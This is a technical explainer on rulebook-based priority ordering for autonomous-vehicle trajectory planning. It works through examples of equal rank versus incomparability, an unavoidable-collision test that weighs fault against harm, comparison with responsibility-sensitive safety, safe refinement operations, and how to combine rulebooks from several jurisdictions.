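*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* uses a different test, which produces more ties. Every two rules must be either ranked or equal in rank, and the test uses only the highest priority level that each trajectory violates. If that level is the same for both, the test compares their largest scores there, and equal scores mean a tie. Suppose collisions are at the top level, two trajectories hit the same object at the same speed, and one also runs a red light. This test counts them as equivalent, while the 2019 test ranks the one that doesn't run the light as better. A result that holds under one test may therefore not hold under the other.

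### Special cases

With a single rule, no higher rule exists, so x ≲ y means simply r(x) ≤ r(y). The trajectory with less violation is better.

In a totally ordered rulebook, step 2 leaves exactly one rule, the most important of those on which the trajectories differ. The trajectory that does better on that rule is strictly better, regardless of how the two compare on less important rules. This is the lexicographic order, and under it any two trajectories can be compared.

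If all the rules are incomparable, none has strictly higher priority than another, so doing better on one rule cannot offset doing worse on another. Then x ≲ y means that r(x) ≤ r(y) for every rule r. This is the *Pareto order*, which the traveler used to compare hotels by price and distance. The order is the same if all the rules have equal rank, because only doing better on a *strictly* higher rule can offset doing worse on another.

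Giving two rules equal rank doesn't permit trading one off against the other. Suppose lane keeping and speed are the only rules and have equal rank. Trajectory x crosses the lane boundary by 1 centimeter and stays within the speed limit, while y keeps to its lane but spends a minute over the limit. The two are incomparable. To trade the speeding off against the lane violation, the designer has to combine the rules into one, for example with a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats standard weighted formulations as the case in which all rules have equal rank, but equal rank alone doesn't determine the weights.

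Most rulebooks mix these cases, with strict priority between some rules and a Pareto comparison between others. Database researchers combined preferences in a similar way before rulebooks existed. *Preference Queries* describes a graph whose nodes are preferences and whose edges are priorities. *Preference Elicitation in Prioritized Skyline Queries* (2010) builds such graphs from two operations: giving one preference priority over another, and combining preferences as in the Pareto order. One of its examples has seven attributes, with three ranked above three others and the seventh unranked against the rest.

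Rulebooks allow some graphs that those two operations can't build. In the seven-rule example of Censi and colleagues, for instance, r₁ is above both r₃ and r₅, while r₂ is above r₅ only. The 2010 paper's conditions would require at least one further priority among these four rules (r₁ above r₂, r₂ above r₃, or r₃ above r₅), but a rulebook can omit all three.

### How equal rank differs from incomparability

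Equal rank and incomparability give the same ranking when a rulebook contains only two rules, but they differ once there is a third. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* suggests treating staying within the drivable area and respecting the lane direction as equal in rank, and the safety of property and the safety of animals as incomparable.

Suppose a rulebook contains rules on collisions, lane keeping and clearance, and the designer has put collisions above lane keeping. Trajectory x avoids a collision by passing 0.4 meters too close to a parked car. Trajectory y leaves enough room but ends in a collision at 3 meters per second.

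| Rule | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | 3 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance | 0.4 | 0 |

If clearance and lane keeping have equal rank, collisions also rank above clearance, because a preorder is transitive. Avoiding the collision then outweighs passing too close, so x is better. If clearance and lane keeping are incomparable and the designer has stated no other priority, collisions and clearance are also incomparable. x and y are therefore incomparable too, and the rulebook permits the collision.

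The same applies to lower-ranked rules. If comfort ranks below lane keeping, it also ranks below any rule equal in rank to lane keeping, so doing better on that rule makes up for a rougher ride. A rule incomparable to lane keeping does not rank above comfort unless the designer states that it does.

A designer who leaves two rules incomparable has to check how each ranks against every other rule, because ranking one of them above or below a third rule doesn't rank the other. The overtaking rulebook does this correctly for clearance and lane keeping, placing both below blockage and above path length.

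### An unavoidable collision

Censi and colleagues tested how changing the priorities alters a car's response to a collision it can't avoid. They used planning software for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, set up for driving on the left. The test was the 12-meter case from earlier, in which the car is traveling at 9.5 meters per second with its braking limited to 3.5 meters per second squared, and a vehicle in each lane is approaching at 1.0 meter per second.

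The car needs about 12.9 meters to stop. This takes 9.5 / 3.5 ≈ 2.7 seconds, during which the vehicles come another 2.7 meters closer, so the car would need a gap of about 15.6 meters to stop before reaching them.

The violation metric is the car's expected forward speed at impact if it brakes as hard as it can. The paper gives no impact speeds, but it is possible to estimate them. When the car stays in its lane, the gap closes at 10.5 meters per second to begin with, so the closing speed at impact is

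√(10.5² − 2 × 3.5 × 12) ≈ 5.1 meters per second.

The other vehicle contributes 1.0 of this, which leaves about 4.1 for the car. Swerving gives the car more distance to brake. If we assume, for illustration, that the swerve adds 1 meter to the gap, the same calculation gives about 3.4 meters per second.

In the first version of the test, a single rule covers all collisions. The planner swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane because this lowers the impact speed. In the second version, one rule measures collisions for which the car is at fault, and a lower-priority rule measures collisions that someone else causes. Hitting the vehicle in the opposite lane counts as the car's fault, while hitting the vehicle in the car's own lane counts as the other driver's fault because that driver is going against traffic.

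| Rule | Stay in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: any collision | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Version 2: at fault (higher) | 0 | 3.4 |
| Version 2: not at fault (lower) | 4.1 | 0 |

In the second version, the at-fault rule decides the comparison, so the car stays in its lane and hits harder, even though the available trajectories and their physical consequences are the same in both versions. The experiment shows that changing the rules and their order can reverse the planner's choice. It doesn't show which choice leads to fewer injuries, and its metric is a poor measure of harm because hitting a truck and hitting a motorcycle at the same speed get the same score.

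### Should fault come before harm?

One objection to the second version is that it puts blame above harm. Because fault ranks strictly first, the difference in speed doesn't matter. A car would choose a crash at 15 meters per second that was someone else's fault over a bump at 0.5 meters per second that was its own. The people this puts at risk include the car's passengers, who are not to blame either. The order also suits the manufacturer, which has a financial interest in avoiding liability.

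The order still has some merit. Swerving would move the danger from a driver on the wrong side of the road to one who is driving correctly, and many people would object to that even if the impact were slightly gentler. A car that stays in its lane is also easier for others to predict. These reasons have some force when the two impacts are about equally severe, as in the test, but they seem much too weak to justify a fatal crash in place of a scratch.

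Putting harm first also has a drawback. Exact ties are rare, so a rule on fault ranked below a precise measure of harm would almost never affect the choice between two collisions. The car would swerve into a blameless driver to reduce its impact speed by a hundredth of a meter per second. A designer could avoid both extremes by ranking harm in broad bands first, then fault, then the precise measure of harm. Fault would then matter only between collisions in the same band, though someone would still have to choose the bands' boundaries.

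Censi and colleagues argue that rules and priorities on safety and liability must be part of national and global regulation, following an informed public debate, and that "it should not be up to engineers to choose these important aspects." In their view, human safety belongs at the top, and the order of the other groups of rules is open to discussion. The at-fault example is hard to reconcile with putting human safety first if the collisions could injure people, because it ranks fault above severity.

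If the rulebook leaves the two collision rules incomparable, staying in the lane and swerving are both optimal, and the choice between them depends on how engineers built the planner. Until regulators set a priority, manufacturers will set it in their software, whether or not they write it down.

### Comparison with responsibility-sensitive safety

The 2019 paper says that its at-fault example "fully captures the concept" of responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically. It defines a safe distance between road users and states how each must respond when the distance becomes unsafe, such as by braking at a minimum rate after a set response time. A road user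 who fails to respond properly is responsible for a collision that follows.

In the collision test, RSS would probably recommend the same choice as the second version. For two cars approaching each other, the safe distance includes the braking distances of both. Even with no response time, and with both braking at 3.5 meters per second squared, it is

9.5² / 7 + 1.0² / 7 ≈ 13.0 meters.

At 12 meters the situation is already dangerous, and both drivers must brake. If the car brakes as required and the wrong-way vehicle keeps moving, the driver of that vehicle is responsible. RSS also requires a car to evade an accident that another driver is causing, but only if it can do so without a collision and without neglecting its duties to other road users, so it doesn't require the car to swerve into the other vehicle.

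The two-rule example captures much of this duty to evade. Collisions caused by others still count as violations, so the car avoids them when it can do so without causing a collision itself. The example also adds something to RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop. The two-rule example still ranks a slower impact above a faster one in that case.

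But "fully captures" is too strong, because the example assumes that someone can already tell who is at fault, which most of the RSS definitions are meant to determine. Even with those definitions, fault is not always clear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that swerves around a stopped vehicle at the last moment, so that the car following it hits the stopped vehicle. The following driver was entitled to assume that the car in front had kept a safe distance, and the driver who swerved, who had not kept one, was not in the collision. The designer of a rulebook would have to decide which collision rule this crash should count under.

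The example also scores only collisions, whereas RSS applies before anyone crashes. Consider a car that follows another at 25 meters per second with a gap of 5 meters. If the front car can brake at 8 meters per second squared and the rear car at 4, the safe distance is

25² / 8 − 25² / 16 ≈ 39 meters,

even with no response time. The rear car is violating RSS, but as long as nobody crashes, it scores zero on both collision rules.

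Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the RSS rules and the model's assumptions hold. The two-rule example has no such guarantee, because it ranks the outcomes available to one car and doesn't specify how others should drive. A designer could bring a rulebook closer to RSS by adding rules that measure how far a car falls short of the safe distance and the required response.

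## Refining a rulebook without contradicting it

Several parties are likely to contribute to one rulebook. A legislature might set a few priorities, a manufacturer might add others, and an engineer might later add a rule about comfort. Each change can alter how the rulebook ranks trajectories, so those who made the earlier choices need to know whether those choices still hold. Censi and colleagues identify three kinds of change that never reverse or erase an earlier preference.

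Konstantin Slutsky, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, gave Iowa State University an example of how refinement could divide the work between lawmakers and manufacturers. In his example, the law makes avoiding harm to humans or property the top priority, but doesn't rank staying in the lane against staying away from the curb. Each manufacturer can then rank those two rules as it likes, as long as both stay below the top one.

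### What a safe change preserves

A change to a rulebook is safe if every strict preference between trajectories survives it. If <₁ is the strict order before the change and <₂ the strict order after it, then

x <₁ y implies x <₂ y.

The change may decide pairs that were tied or incomparable, in either direction.

A safe change can remove trajectories from the optimal set but can't add any. If one available trajectory was strictly better than another before the change, it still is afterward, so the worse one can't become optimal. Therefore, if a manufacturer's car follows a safely changed version of the law's rulebook and finds an optimal trajectory, that trajectory is also optimal under the law's rulebook.

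Censi and colleagues call the changed rulebook a *strict refinement* of the original, but the subscripts in their definition are reversed. Under Definition 18, R₁ is a strict refinement of R₂ when <₂ refines <₁, which would make the original a refinement of the changed version. In Theorem 19, which states that the three operations are safe, R₁ is the original and R₂, the result of applying them, is the refinement. The proofs agree with the theorem. The version of the paper on Aptiv's website has the same error.

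The three operations are *priority refinement*, which adds priorities between existing rules, *aggregation*, which replaces rules of equal rank by one rule, and *augmentation*, which adds a rule below all the others. They affect different pairs of trajectories:

| Operation | Strict preferences | Ties | Incomparable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority refinement | Kept | Kept | May become strict preferences |
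| Aggregation | Kept | Kept | May become strict preferences or ties |
| Augmentation | Kept | May become strict preferences | Stay incomparable |

Priority refinement and aggregation preserve the whole induced order, so if x ≲₁ y before the change, then x ≲₂ y after it. Augmentation doesn't, because it can break ties. When x and y are tied, both x ≲ y and y ≲ x hold, and breaking the tie makes one of them false.

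### Priority refinement

A priority refinement keeps the same rules and adds priority relations between them, which appear as new arrows in the rulebook's graph. It must keep every existing relation, and strict priorities must stay strict.

The second condition forbids adding arrows that would undo a strict ranking. Suppose collisions rank strictly above lane keeping, and someone adds an arrow that makes lane keeping rank at least as high as collisions. All the original arrows remain, but there are now paths both ways between the two rules, so they have equal rank. A trajectory that crosses the line by 0.3 meters to avoid a collision is then no longer better than one that stays in its lane and collides.

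One permitted refinement of the overtaking rulebook from the previous section is to rank clearance and lane keeping, which the rulebook leaves incomparable. The rulebook already ranks b, c and d above a, and c above d. Ranking the two rules also determines how b compares with c and d.

| Added priority | Order of trajectories, best first |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping above clearance | b, c, d, a |
| Clearance above lane keeping | c, d, b, a |

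Both orders keep the original four preferences. The order c, b, d, a would keep them too, but no ranking of these rules produces it. Trajectories c and d have the same scores on clearance and lane keeping, so neither rule can put b between them. A designer who wants that order has to change a rule or add one.

Priority refinement is safe because the comparison test uses only strict priorities. Suppose the new rulebook has the same rules and keeps every strict priority, and that trajectory x is at least as good as y under the old rulebook (x ≲₁ y). For each rule on which x does worse than y, the old rulebook has a strictly higher rule on which x does better. That rule is still strictly higher in the new rulebook, so x ≲₂ y. If x was strictly better than y, the two differ on at least one rule. Trajectories that differ on a rule can't tie, so y ≲₂ x is false and x is still strictly better.

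A rulebook therefore refines another with the same rules, without contradicting it, if it keeps every strict priority. A regulator can check this for a manufacturer's rulebook without simulating any traffic. Even the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues estimate for Massachusetts or Singapore form only 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. The check requires the manufacturer to use the regulator's violation metrics unchanged.

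Losing a strict priority is generally unsafe. If r′ ranks above r only in the old rulebook, then only the old rulebook ranks a trajectory that violates just r as better than one that violates just r′. The loss is harmless only if no such pair of trajectories can occur.

The criterion is also more permissive than the published definition, which requires rules of equal rank to stay equal. Ranking one of them above the other preserves every existing strict priority, so it can't reverse a preference between trajectories.

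Chang and colleagues use "refine" in a different sense. Their algorithm swaps the priorities of groups of rules to fit human judgments about pairs of trajectories. A swap loses a strict priority, so it can reverse preferences. For example, going from the first overtaking order to the second reverses the preferences for b over c and for b over d. They also suggest that an ambulance on duty might put progress above staying on its own side of the road. A rulebook with that ranking can't be a refinement of one with the opposite ranking, so a base rulebook for both ambulances and ordinary cars has to leave the two rules unranked relative to each other.

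### Passing a stationary vehicle

Censi and colleagues ran the two overtaking refinements through the planner for nuTonomy's research car, again with left-hand traffic and a stationary vehicle ahead. They kept blockage, lane keeping and path length as before, but measured clearance as the shortfall below C₀. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. When they reversed the order, the path crossed the lane boundary and left enough room.

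These paths correspond to b and c, the top trajectories in the two orders. Unlike the yes-or-no version, the continuous clearance metric distinguishes between gaps smaller than C₀. Suppose C₀ is 1 meter and the car can pass within its lane with a gap of either 0.4 or 0.6 meters. Under the yes-or-no rule, both gaps score 1, so the shorter path wins. Under the continuous rule, the 0.4-meter gap scores 0.6 and the 0.6-meter gap scores 0.4, so a car that puts lane keeping first still moves over as far as its lane allows.

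The paper shows one planned path for each rulebook and gives no measured gaps, so the test demonstrates that the planner follows the priorities. It doesn't show which of the two paths is better driving. An oncoming truck would make c dangerous, but the rules here wouldn't account for it because the clearance rule measures distance only from the stationary vehicle.

### Aggregation

Aggregation replaces two rules of equal rank, r₁ and r₂, by a single rule

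u(x) = f(r₁(x), r₂(x)),

which takes over their place in the rulebook. The function f has to increase strictly with each of its arguments. A weighted sum a·r₁ + b·r₂ qualifies if both weights are positive.

Suppose lane keeping and clearance have equal rank, and three trajectories tie on every other rule:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane crossing (m) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Clearance shortfall (m) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
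| Sum | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sum with lane crossing doubled | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Before aggregation, x is better than y because it does better on both rules, and z is incomparable with x and y. From best to worst, the plain sum gives the order z, x, y, and doubling the weight on lane crossing gives x, z, y. The position of z depends on the weights, but x ranks ahead of y for any positive weights.

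To prove this in general, suppose x ≲₁ y, and take any rule in the new rulebook on which x does worse.

If x does worse than y on the aggregated rule u, then x also does worse on r₁ or r₂, since otherwise u(x) could not exceed u(y). The old rulebook therefore has a rule strictly above r₁ and r₂ on which x does better, and aggregation leaves that rule in place.

If x does worse on another rule, r, the old rulebook has a rule above r on which x does better. The new rulebook keeps that higher rule unless it is r₁ or r₂, which aggregation replaces with u. If x does better on u, then u takes the place of the removed rule. If not, x must do worse on the other merged rule, so x does better on some rule above both r₁ and r₂, and therefore above r.

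Merging r₁ and r₂ keeps strict preferences strict. If x <₁ y and the two trajectories differ on any other rule, that difference remains after the merge, so they can't tie. If they differ only on r₁ or r₂, no higher-priority rule can make up for x being worse on either one. So x must be at least as good as y on both and better on at least one, which means u(x) < u(y).

Aggregation introduces trade-offs into a rulebook. When a weighted sum combines two rules of equal rank, a large enough gain on one makes up for a loss on the other, which equal rank alone never allows. Lercher and colleagues propose that legal guidelines contain only strict priorities, and that each manufacturer or other private party make such trade-offs afterward in its own modeling.

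The requirement that f increase strictly is easy to break. For a simulated highway merge, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* combines the rules on time headway to the front and rear vehicles by taking the larger violation. Leaving uncertainty aside, suppose one maneuver falls short of the desired headway by 2.5 seconds in front and 2.1 seconds behind, and another by 2.5 and 2.4 seconds. The first is strictly better under the two separate rules, but the maximum is 2.5 for both. Their ranking then depends on the comfort rule below, which can place the second maneuver ahead. The paper describes the result as a refinement that contradicts no earlier preference, but taking the maximum doesn't guarantee this. Adding a small multiple of the sum to the maximum fixes the problem. With a multiple of 0.01, the scores become 2.546 and 2.549, so the first maneuver again ranks higher.

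### Changing lanes near an intersection

A second nuTonomy test used an aggregated rule. The car has to turn left at an intersection and should be in the left lane before it gets there, but a stationary vehicle stops it from changing lanes at a suitable distance. The lane-change rule is

ζ(x) = max(0, D − d(x)),

where d(x) is the distance from the intersection at which the car crosses the lane boundary, and D is the distance beyond which crossing carries no penalty. A turning rule, τ(x), adds up how far the car's heading departs from the direction of the lane. Censi and colleagues give the two rules equal rank, below blockage, and combine them as

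ζ(x) + c·τ(x), with c > 0.

The planned path changed with c, though the paper reports no distances or weights. An invented example shows how c can change the path. Suppose D is 30 meters. A sharp lane change crosses the boundary 20 meters before the intersection and has a turning score of 8. A gentle one crosses at 16 meters and has a turning score of 3.

| | Sharp | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-change violation ζ | 10 | 14 |
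| Turning violation τ | 8 | 3 |
| Total with c = 0.5 | 14 | 15.5 |
| Total with c = 1 | 18 | 17 |

The choice switches at c = 0.8. Both lane changes are optimal under the original rulebook, so the weight determines a choice that the equal ranks left undetermined.

One of the two paths shown in the paper uses c = 0, which is not a permitted aggregation because a zero weight removes the turning rule. Suppose a third lane change also crosses at 20 meters but has a turning score of 12. It is strictly worse than the sharp one under the original rulebook, but with c = 0 both score 10 and the planner may return either. Any positive weight would rank them correctly. The paper's formula requires c > 0, so the zero-weight path is best read as a comparison showing what happens without the rule.

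*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* likewise allows a weight of zero on curvature in its comfort rule, although its simulation uses a weight of 1.

### Augmentation

Augmentation adds a rule that ranks strictly below every existing one. Suppose a rulebook has collisions above lane keeping, and an engineer adds a comfort rule that measures peak braking:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (m/s) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
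| Lane crossing (m) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| New rule: peak braking (m/s²) | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Before the addition, x and y tie, and both are better than z. Afterward, y is better than x because it brakes less. Both are still better than z, even though z has the smoothest ride.

The proof relies on the fact that if x <₁ y, then x does better than y on at least one old rule, which outranks the new one. That old rule makes up for any loss on the new rule, and the old rules make up for each other's losses as before. The two trajectories still differ on an old rule, so they can't tie.

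Incomparable trajectories stay incomparable because each still does better than the other on some rule, and no higher-priority rule outweighs that advantage. A comfort rule added at the bottom therefore can't decide between a trajectory with better clearance and one with better lane keeping when neither of those rules has priority over the other.

### Why other additions are destructive

Censi and colleagues call adding a rule a "potentially destructive operation" because a rule added anywhere but the bottom can undo an existing preference. For example, a rulebook might rank collisions above clearance. Trajectory x falls 0.2 meters short of the required clearance and trajectory y falls 0.6 meters short. Neither collides, so x is better. But x spends 4 seconds over the speed limit and y spends none, so adding a speed rule above clearance would make y better.

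| Where the speed rule goes | Result |
|---|---|
| Above collisions | y is better |
| Between collisions and clearance | y is better |
| Below collisions, unranked against clearance | Incomparable |
| Below clearance | x is better |

Leaving the new rule unranked erases the preference for x, and later permitted steps can then reverse it. Suppose the designer gives speed and clearance equal rank and aggregates them as the clearance shortfall plus w times the seconds of speeding. Then x scores 0.2 + 4w and y scores 0.6, so x is better if w is below 0.1, they tie at 0.1, and y is better above it. Each later step is safe relative to the rulebook just before it, but the whole sequence is not safe relative to the original.

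If the priorities among the old rules stay in place, adding a rule can change the preference between two trajectories only when they score differently on the new rule. Engineers who add a rule near the top can therefore focus their retesting on situations where the possible trajectories score differently on it.

Sometimes a change to a rulebook is meant to reverse its preferences. If a rulebook has no rule about safe following distance, for example, any preference for tailgating should be dropped. But this creates a problem for people who relied on the old rulebook, because none of its guarantees carry over to the new one.

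This also restricts how designers can adapt one rulebook to many places. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a base rulebook of widely shared priorities that designers make more precise for each jurisdiction through the three operations. But a local traffic rule usually has to outrank comfort, and if the base rulebook includes comfort, adding the local rule above it is destructive. Designers should therefore end the base rulebook at the level where local rules enter, and add comfort and similar rules afterward. Reserving a place with a dummy rule that always scores zero doesn't help, because filling it in later has the same effect as inserting a new rule. Joining whole rulebooks from different authorities raises similar problems.

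Two other common edits also fall outside the safe operations, and one is splitting a rule. In the unavoidable-collision test, replacing the single collision rule with an at-fault rule above a not-at-fault rule reversed the planner's choice between swerving and staying in the lane. Lercher and colleagues propose a similar split for legal guidelines. If vulnerability becomes legally relevant, a lawmaker can divide the concern about collisions into two, one for more vulnerable robots and one for less vulnerable robots, and rank them. In a rulebook, such a split could also reverse preferences.

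The other is changing a threshold. Gaps of 1.1 and 1.4 meters tie when the required clearance is 1 meter, but the larger gap is better when the requirement rises to 1.5 meters, as in an earlier example. If the closer pass has the shorter path, it is therefore better before the change and worse after it. Learning a threshold from data can reverse preferences in this way even if the priorities stay the same.

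### Embeddings, the general theorem

Censi and colleagues derive the safety of the three operations from a more general result about maps between rulebooks. A map φ assigns each old rule to a rule in the new rulebook. It is *aggregative* if every new rule with old rules assigned to it is a strictly increasing function of those old rules. It is an *embedding* if it also preserves priorities, so that r ≤ r′ implies φ(r) ≤ φ(r′) and r < r′ implies φ(r) < φ(r′).

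The theorem requires the map φ to be *surjective*, meaning that every new rule comes from at least one old rule. If such an embedding exists, the new rulebook preserves the whole induced order. For a priority refinement, φ sends each rule to itself. For an aggregation, φ sends the merged rules to their replacement and every other rule to itself.

The function has to be strictly increasing. Suppose a designer collapses an entire rulebook into one rule u. If two trajectories have equal scores on every old rule, they tie, so u has to give them equal values and therefore depends only on the old scores. If trajectory x does at least as well as trajectory y on every old rule and better on one, x is strictly better, so u(x) has to be smaller than u(y).

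The proof of the theorem moves up through the rules, like the proof in the previous section that preferences can't cycle. Suppose x ≲₁ y but x does worse on some new rule u. Then x does worse on an old rule that φ sends to u, so there is a strictly higher old rule on which x does better. Its image, u₁, ranks strictly above u. If x does better on u₁, the proof is complete. If not, x must do worse on another old rule that φ sends to u₁, which leads to a still higher rule, and so on. As before, this process can end only at a rule on which x does better.

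The general version allows merges that the basic definition of aggregation doesn't mention, including merging incomparable rules in one step. It also rules out merging a rule with one strictly above it, since the result would have to rank above itself. For example, suppose collisions rank above comfort, and someone merges the two by adding discomfort to 50 times the impact speed. A ride with no discomfort that ends in a collision at 1 meter per second totals 50, so it ranks as better than a collision-free ride with a discomfort score of 60.

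Merges can also conflict with each other. Suppose lane keeping ranks above comfort, clearance ranks above progress, and there are no other priorities. Merging lane keeping with progress is safe on its own, and so is merging clearance with comfort, but doing both would require each merged rule to rank above the other.

Censi and colleagues define a *dominant* embedding, in which every rule without an old counterpart ranks strictly below every rule that has one. It preserves strict preferences, as augmentation does, and lets a designer add several rules at the bottom at once, with any priorities among them. If the added rules are incomparable, an old tie can become an incomparable pair.

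### Completing a rulebook to a total order

Planners often need a totally ordered rulebook, and the criterion about strict priorities shows that any rulebook can be refined into one. The designer lists the rules from the top, each time choosing any rule that has no unlisted rule strictly above it. Such a rule always exists because a rulebook is finite and strict priorities can't form a loop. The list has the same rules and keeps every strict priority, so it keeps every strict preference between trajectories. Rules of equal rank can go in either order, or the designer can aggregate them first.

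*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* states the same result and credits it to a 2026 journal paper by Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli. It adds that any trajectory optimal under the completed rulebook is also optimal under the original. This follows because a safe change never adds optimal trajectories.

A rulebook usually has many completions. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* describes the 2019 approach as enumerating all the total orders compatible with a rulebook. The overtaking rulebook has only two completions, but ten rules with no priorities among them have 10! = 3,628,800, so enumeration is practical only when the designer has already ranked most of the rules.

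Some completions are also foolish. Suppose collisions rank above both lane keeping and clearance, lane keeping ranks above comfort, and clearance ranks above progress. There are six ways to complete this rulebook, and one of them is

collisions > lane keeping > comfort > clearance > progress.

A refinement can put comfort above clearance, so that a slightly smoother ride justifies passing very close to a cyclist. This doesn't contradict the original rulebook, which didn't rank comfort against clearance. If a rulebook has no priorities at all, every ordering is a valid completion, including one that puts comfort above avoiding collisions. A refinement is therefore guaranteed to respect only the priorities that the law contains.

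Completing the order by ranking rules can also rule out compromises. Suppose lane keeping and clearance are incomparable and the car has three options:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane crossing (m) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Clearance shortfall (m) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |

All three are optimal under the original rulebook. Ranking lane keeping first selects y, and ranking clearance first selects z. Neither ranking selects x, which crosses the line a little and passes a little too close, though many drivers would probably choose it. Giving the two rules equal rank and adding their scores selects x, because its total of 0.6 is lower than the other two totals, 0.8 and 0.9. A designer who wants this kind of compromise therefore has to aggregate the rules and choose the weights.

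## Combining rulebooks from several sources

Traffic laws differ between countries, but they overlap so much that writing a new rulebook for each would be wasteful. Censi and colleagues suggest an "international rulebook" of rules that hold everywhere. Each region would add its own rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, and each manufacturer would decide whatever the authorities left open.

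The rulebooks formalism has no single operation for merging two rulebooks. Priority refinement, aggregation and augmentation each modify a single rulebook. A designer can build some combinations with these operations, but no method can preserve both rulebooks' preferences in every case. Suppose a national rulebook has a noise rule but no bus-lane rule, and a city's rulebook has a bus-lane rule but no noise rule. Trajectory x is quieter than y but spends longer in the bus lane, and the two score equally on every other rule. Then x is better under the national rulebook and y is better under the city's. Any combined ranking has to drop at least one of these preferences, so someone has to decide which to drop.

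### Placing one rulebook below another

One way to decide is to rank every rule of one rulebook strictly above every rule of the other, leaving the priorities within each as they are. Lercher and colleagues prove that this preserves every strict preference of the upper rulebook, provided that the two have no rules in common. The result extends augmentation from a single added rule to a whole rulebook. The outcome for two trajectories, x and y, depends first on how they compare under the upper rulebook:

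| Upper rulebook alone | Combined rulebook |
|---|---|
| x is strictly better | x is strictly better |
| x and y tie | Same result as the lower rulebook |
| x and y are incomparable | x and y are incomparable |

The first and third rows follow as they do for augmentation. In the first row, x is strictly better under the upper rulebook, so it does better on at least one upper rule. That gain makes up for any loss on the lower rules, and gains on upper rules make up for losses on other upper rules as before. In the third row, x and y are incomparable under the upper rulebook, and no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on an upper one. In the second row, x and y have equal scores on all the upper rules, so the comparison uses only the lower rules, which keep their own priorities.

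Designers can stack any number of rulebooks in this way, such as national law above city rules above a manufacturer's preferences. A lower rulebook matters only when the options tie under every rulebook above it. To choose between two rules that the law leaves unranked, a manufacturer therefore needs a priority refinement rather than its own layer.

If the manufacturer repeats a legal rule in its own layer, the copy has no effect, because trajectories that tie on the legal rules also tie on the copy. A stricter version can have an effect, because it can rank trajectories that all comply with the law. Adding it below the legal layer can't reverse existing preferences, whereas raising the threshold in the legal rule itself can.

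### Taking the union of two rulebooks

Layering gives one authority complete precedence. Taking the union is more even-handed, since it keeps all the rules and priorities from both rulebooks and includes shared rules once. The designer must then add every priority that follows from a chain of others, so that the priority relation is transitive.

Suppose a national rulebook ranks clearance above lane keeping and a city's ranks lane keeping above clearance. All other rules tie for these two trajectories:

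| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Lane crossing (m) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Clearance shortfall (m) | 0 | 0.3 |

x is strictly better than y under the national rulebook but strictly worse under the city's. The union of the two rulebooks contains arrows both ways between the two rules, so the rules have equal rank. This makes x and y incomparable, so the union preserves neither authority's strict preference.

The damage can spread to rules that nobody disputes. Suppose the national rulebook also has a speed rule, ranked between clearance and lane keeping, and the city's has none. The union now contains the loop

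lane keeping ≤ speed ≤ clearance ≤ lane keeping,

which makes all three rules equal in rank. Now compare a trajectory that speeds for 5 seconds and leaves enough clearance with one that keeps to the limit but passes 0.3 meters too close. The speeding one is better under the national rulebook because clearance outranks speed. It is also better under the city's, where clearance is the only rule on which the two differ. But under the union they are incomparable, so the union has lost a preference that both authorities shared.

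This can go unnoticed in a rulebook because a preorder allows rules to have equal rank. Lercher and colleagues avoid the problem by using partial orders, which don't allow equal rank. When a regulator adds priorities to one of their guidelines, their method closes the relation under transitivity and checks for loops. If there are none, the result is the least restrictive guideline that contains the new priorities. If there is a loop, the priorities in it conflict, and the regulator has to resolve them. Anyone forming a union of rulebooks should run the same check, which standard graph algorithms can do quickly even for hundreds of rules.

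Two rulebooks can conflict when combined even if they never rank the same two rules in opposite orders, so checking for such reversals isn't enough. Suppose the national rulebook puts clearance above lane keeping, and speed above the bus-lane rule. The city rulebook puts lane keeping above speed, and the bus-lane rule above clearance. Together, these four priorities form a loop.

A union without loops can still lose preferences, because each rulebook may add rules that don't rank below all of the other's rules. If two rulebooks have the same rules and metrics, a designer can instead keep only the strict priorities they share. Both originals are then safe refinements of the result. For example, if both authorities rank collisions first but don't agree on the order of clearance and lane keeping, the result puts collisions above both and leaves those two unranked. Several countries could extract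 a common base from their existing rulebooks this way, while leaving their disagreements visible and unresolved.

### Local rules that outrank base rules

Regional rules often have to rank above a rule already in the base, such as comfort, and inserting a rule there can reverse the base's preferences. Sometimes the region wants this reversal. For example, a city that ranks a bus-lane rule above comfort wants cars to stay out of the bus lane even if they have to brake harder. No operation that preserves the base's preferences can produce this result.

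The base can still include standard rules for comfort and progress if it leaves room for local rules above them. It can be split into two rulebooks, a core with the safety rules and a tail with the comfort and progress rules, and each region then inserts its own rulebook between them. By the layering result, every strict preference under the core holds in every region. A preference from the tail holds only between trajectories that tie on the local rules as well as the core. Manufacturers therefore know in advance which preferences they can rely on.

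Some local rules won't fit in the place provided for them. For example, if clearance is in the core and a city needs a rule that outranks it, the base's authors have to revise the core. They should publish a new version with a list of changes, since every region and manufacturer that built on the old version will have to recheck its own rulebook.

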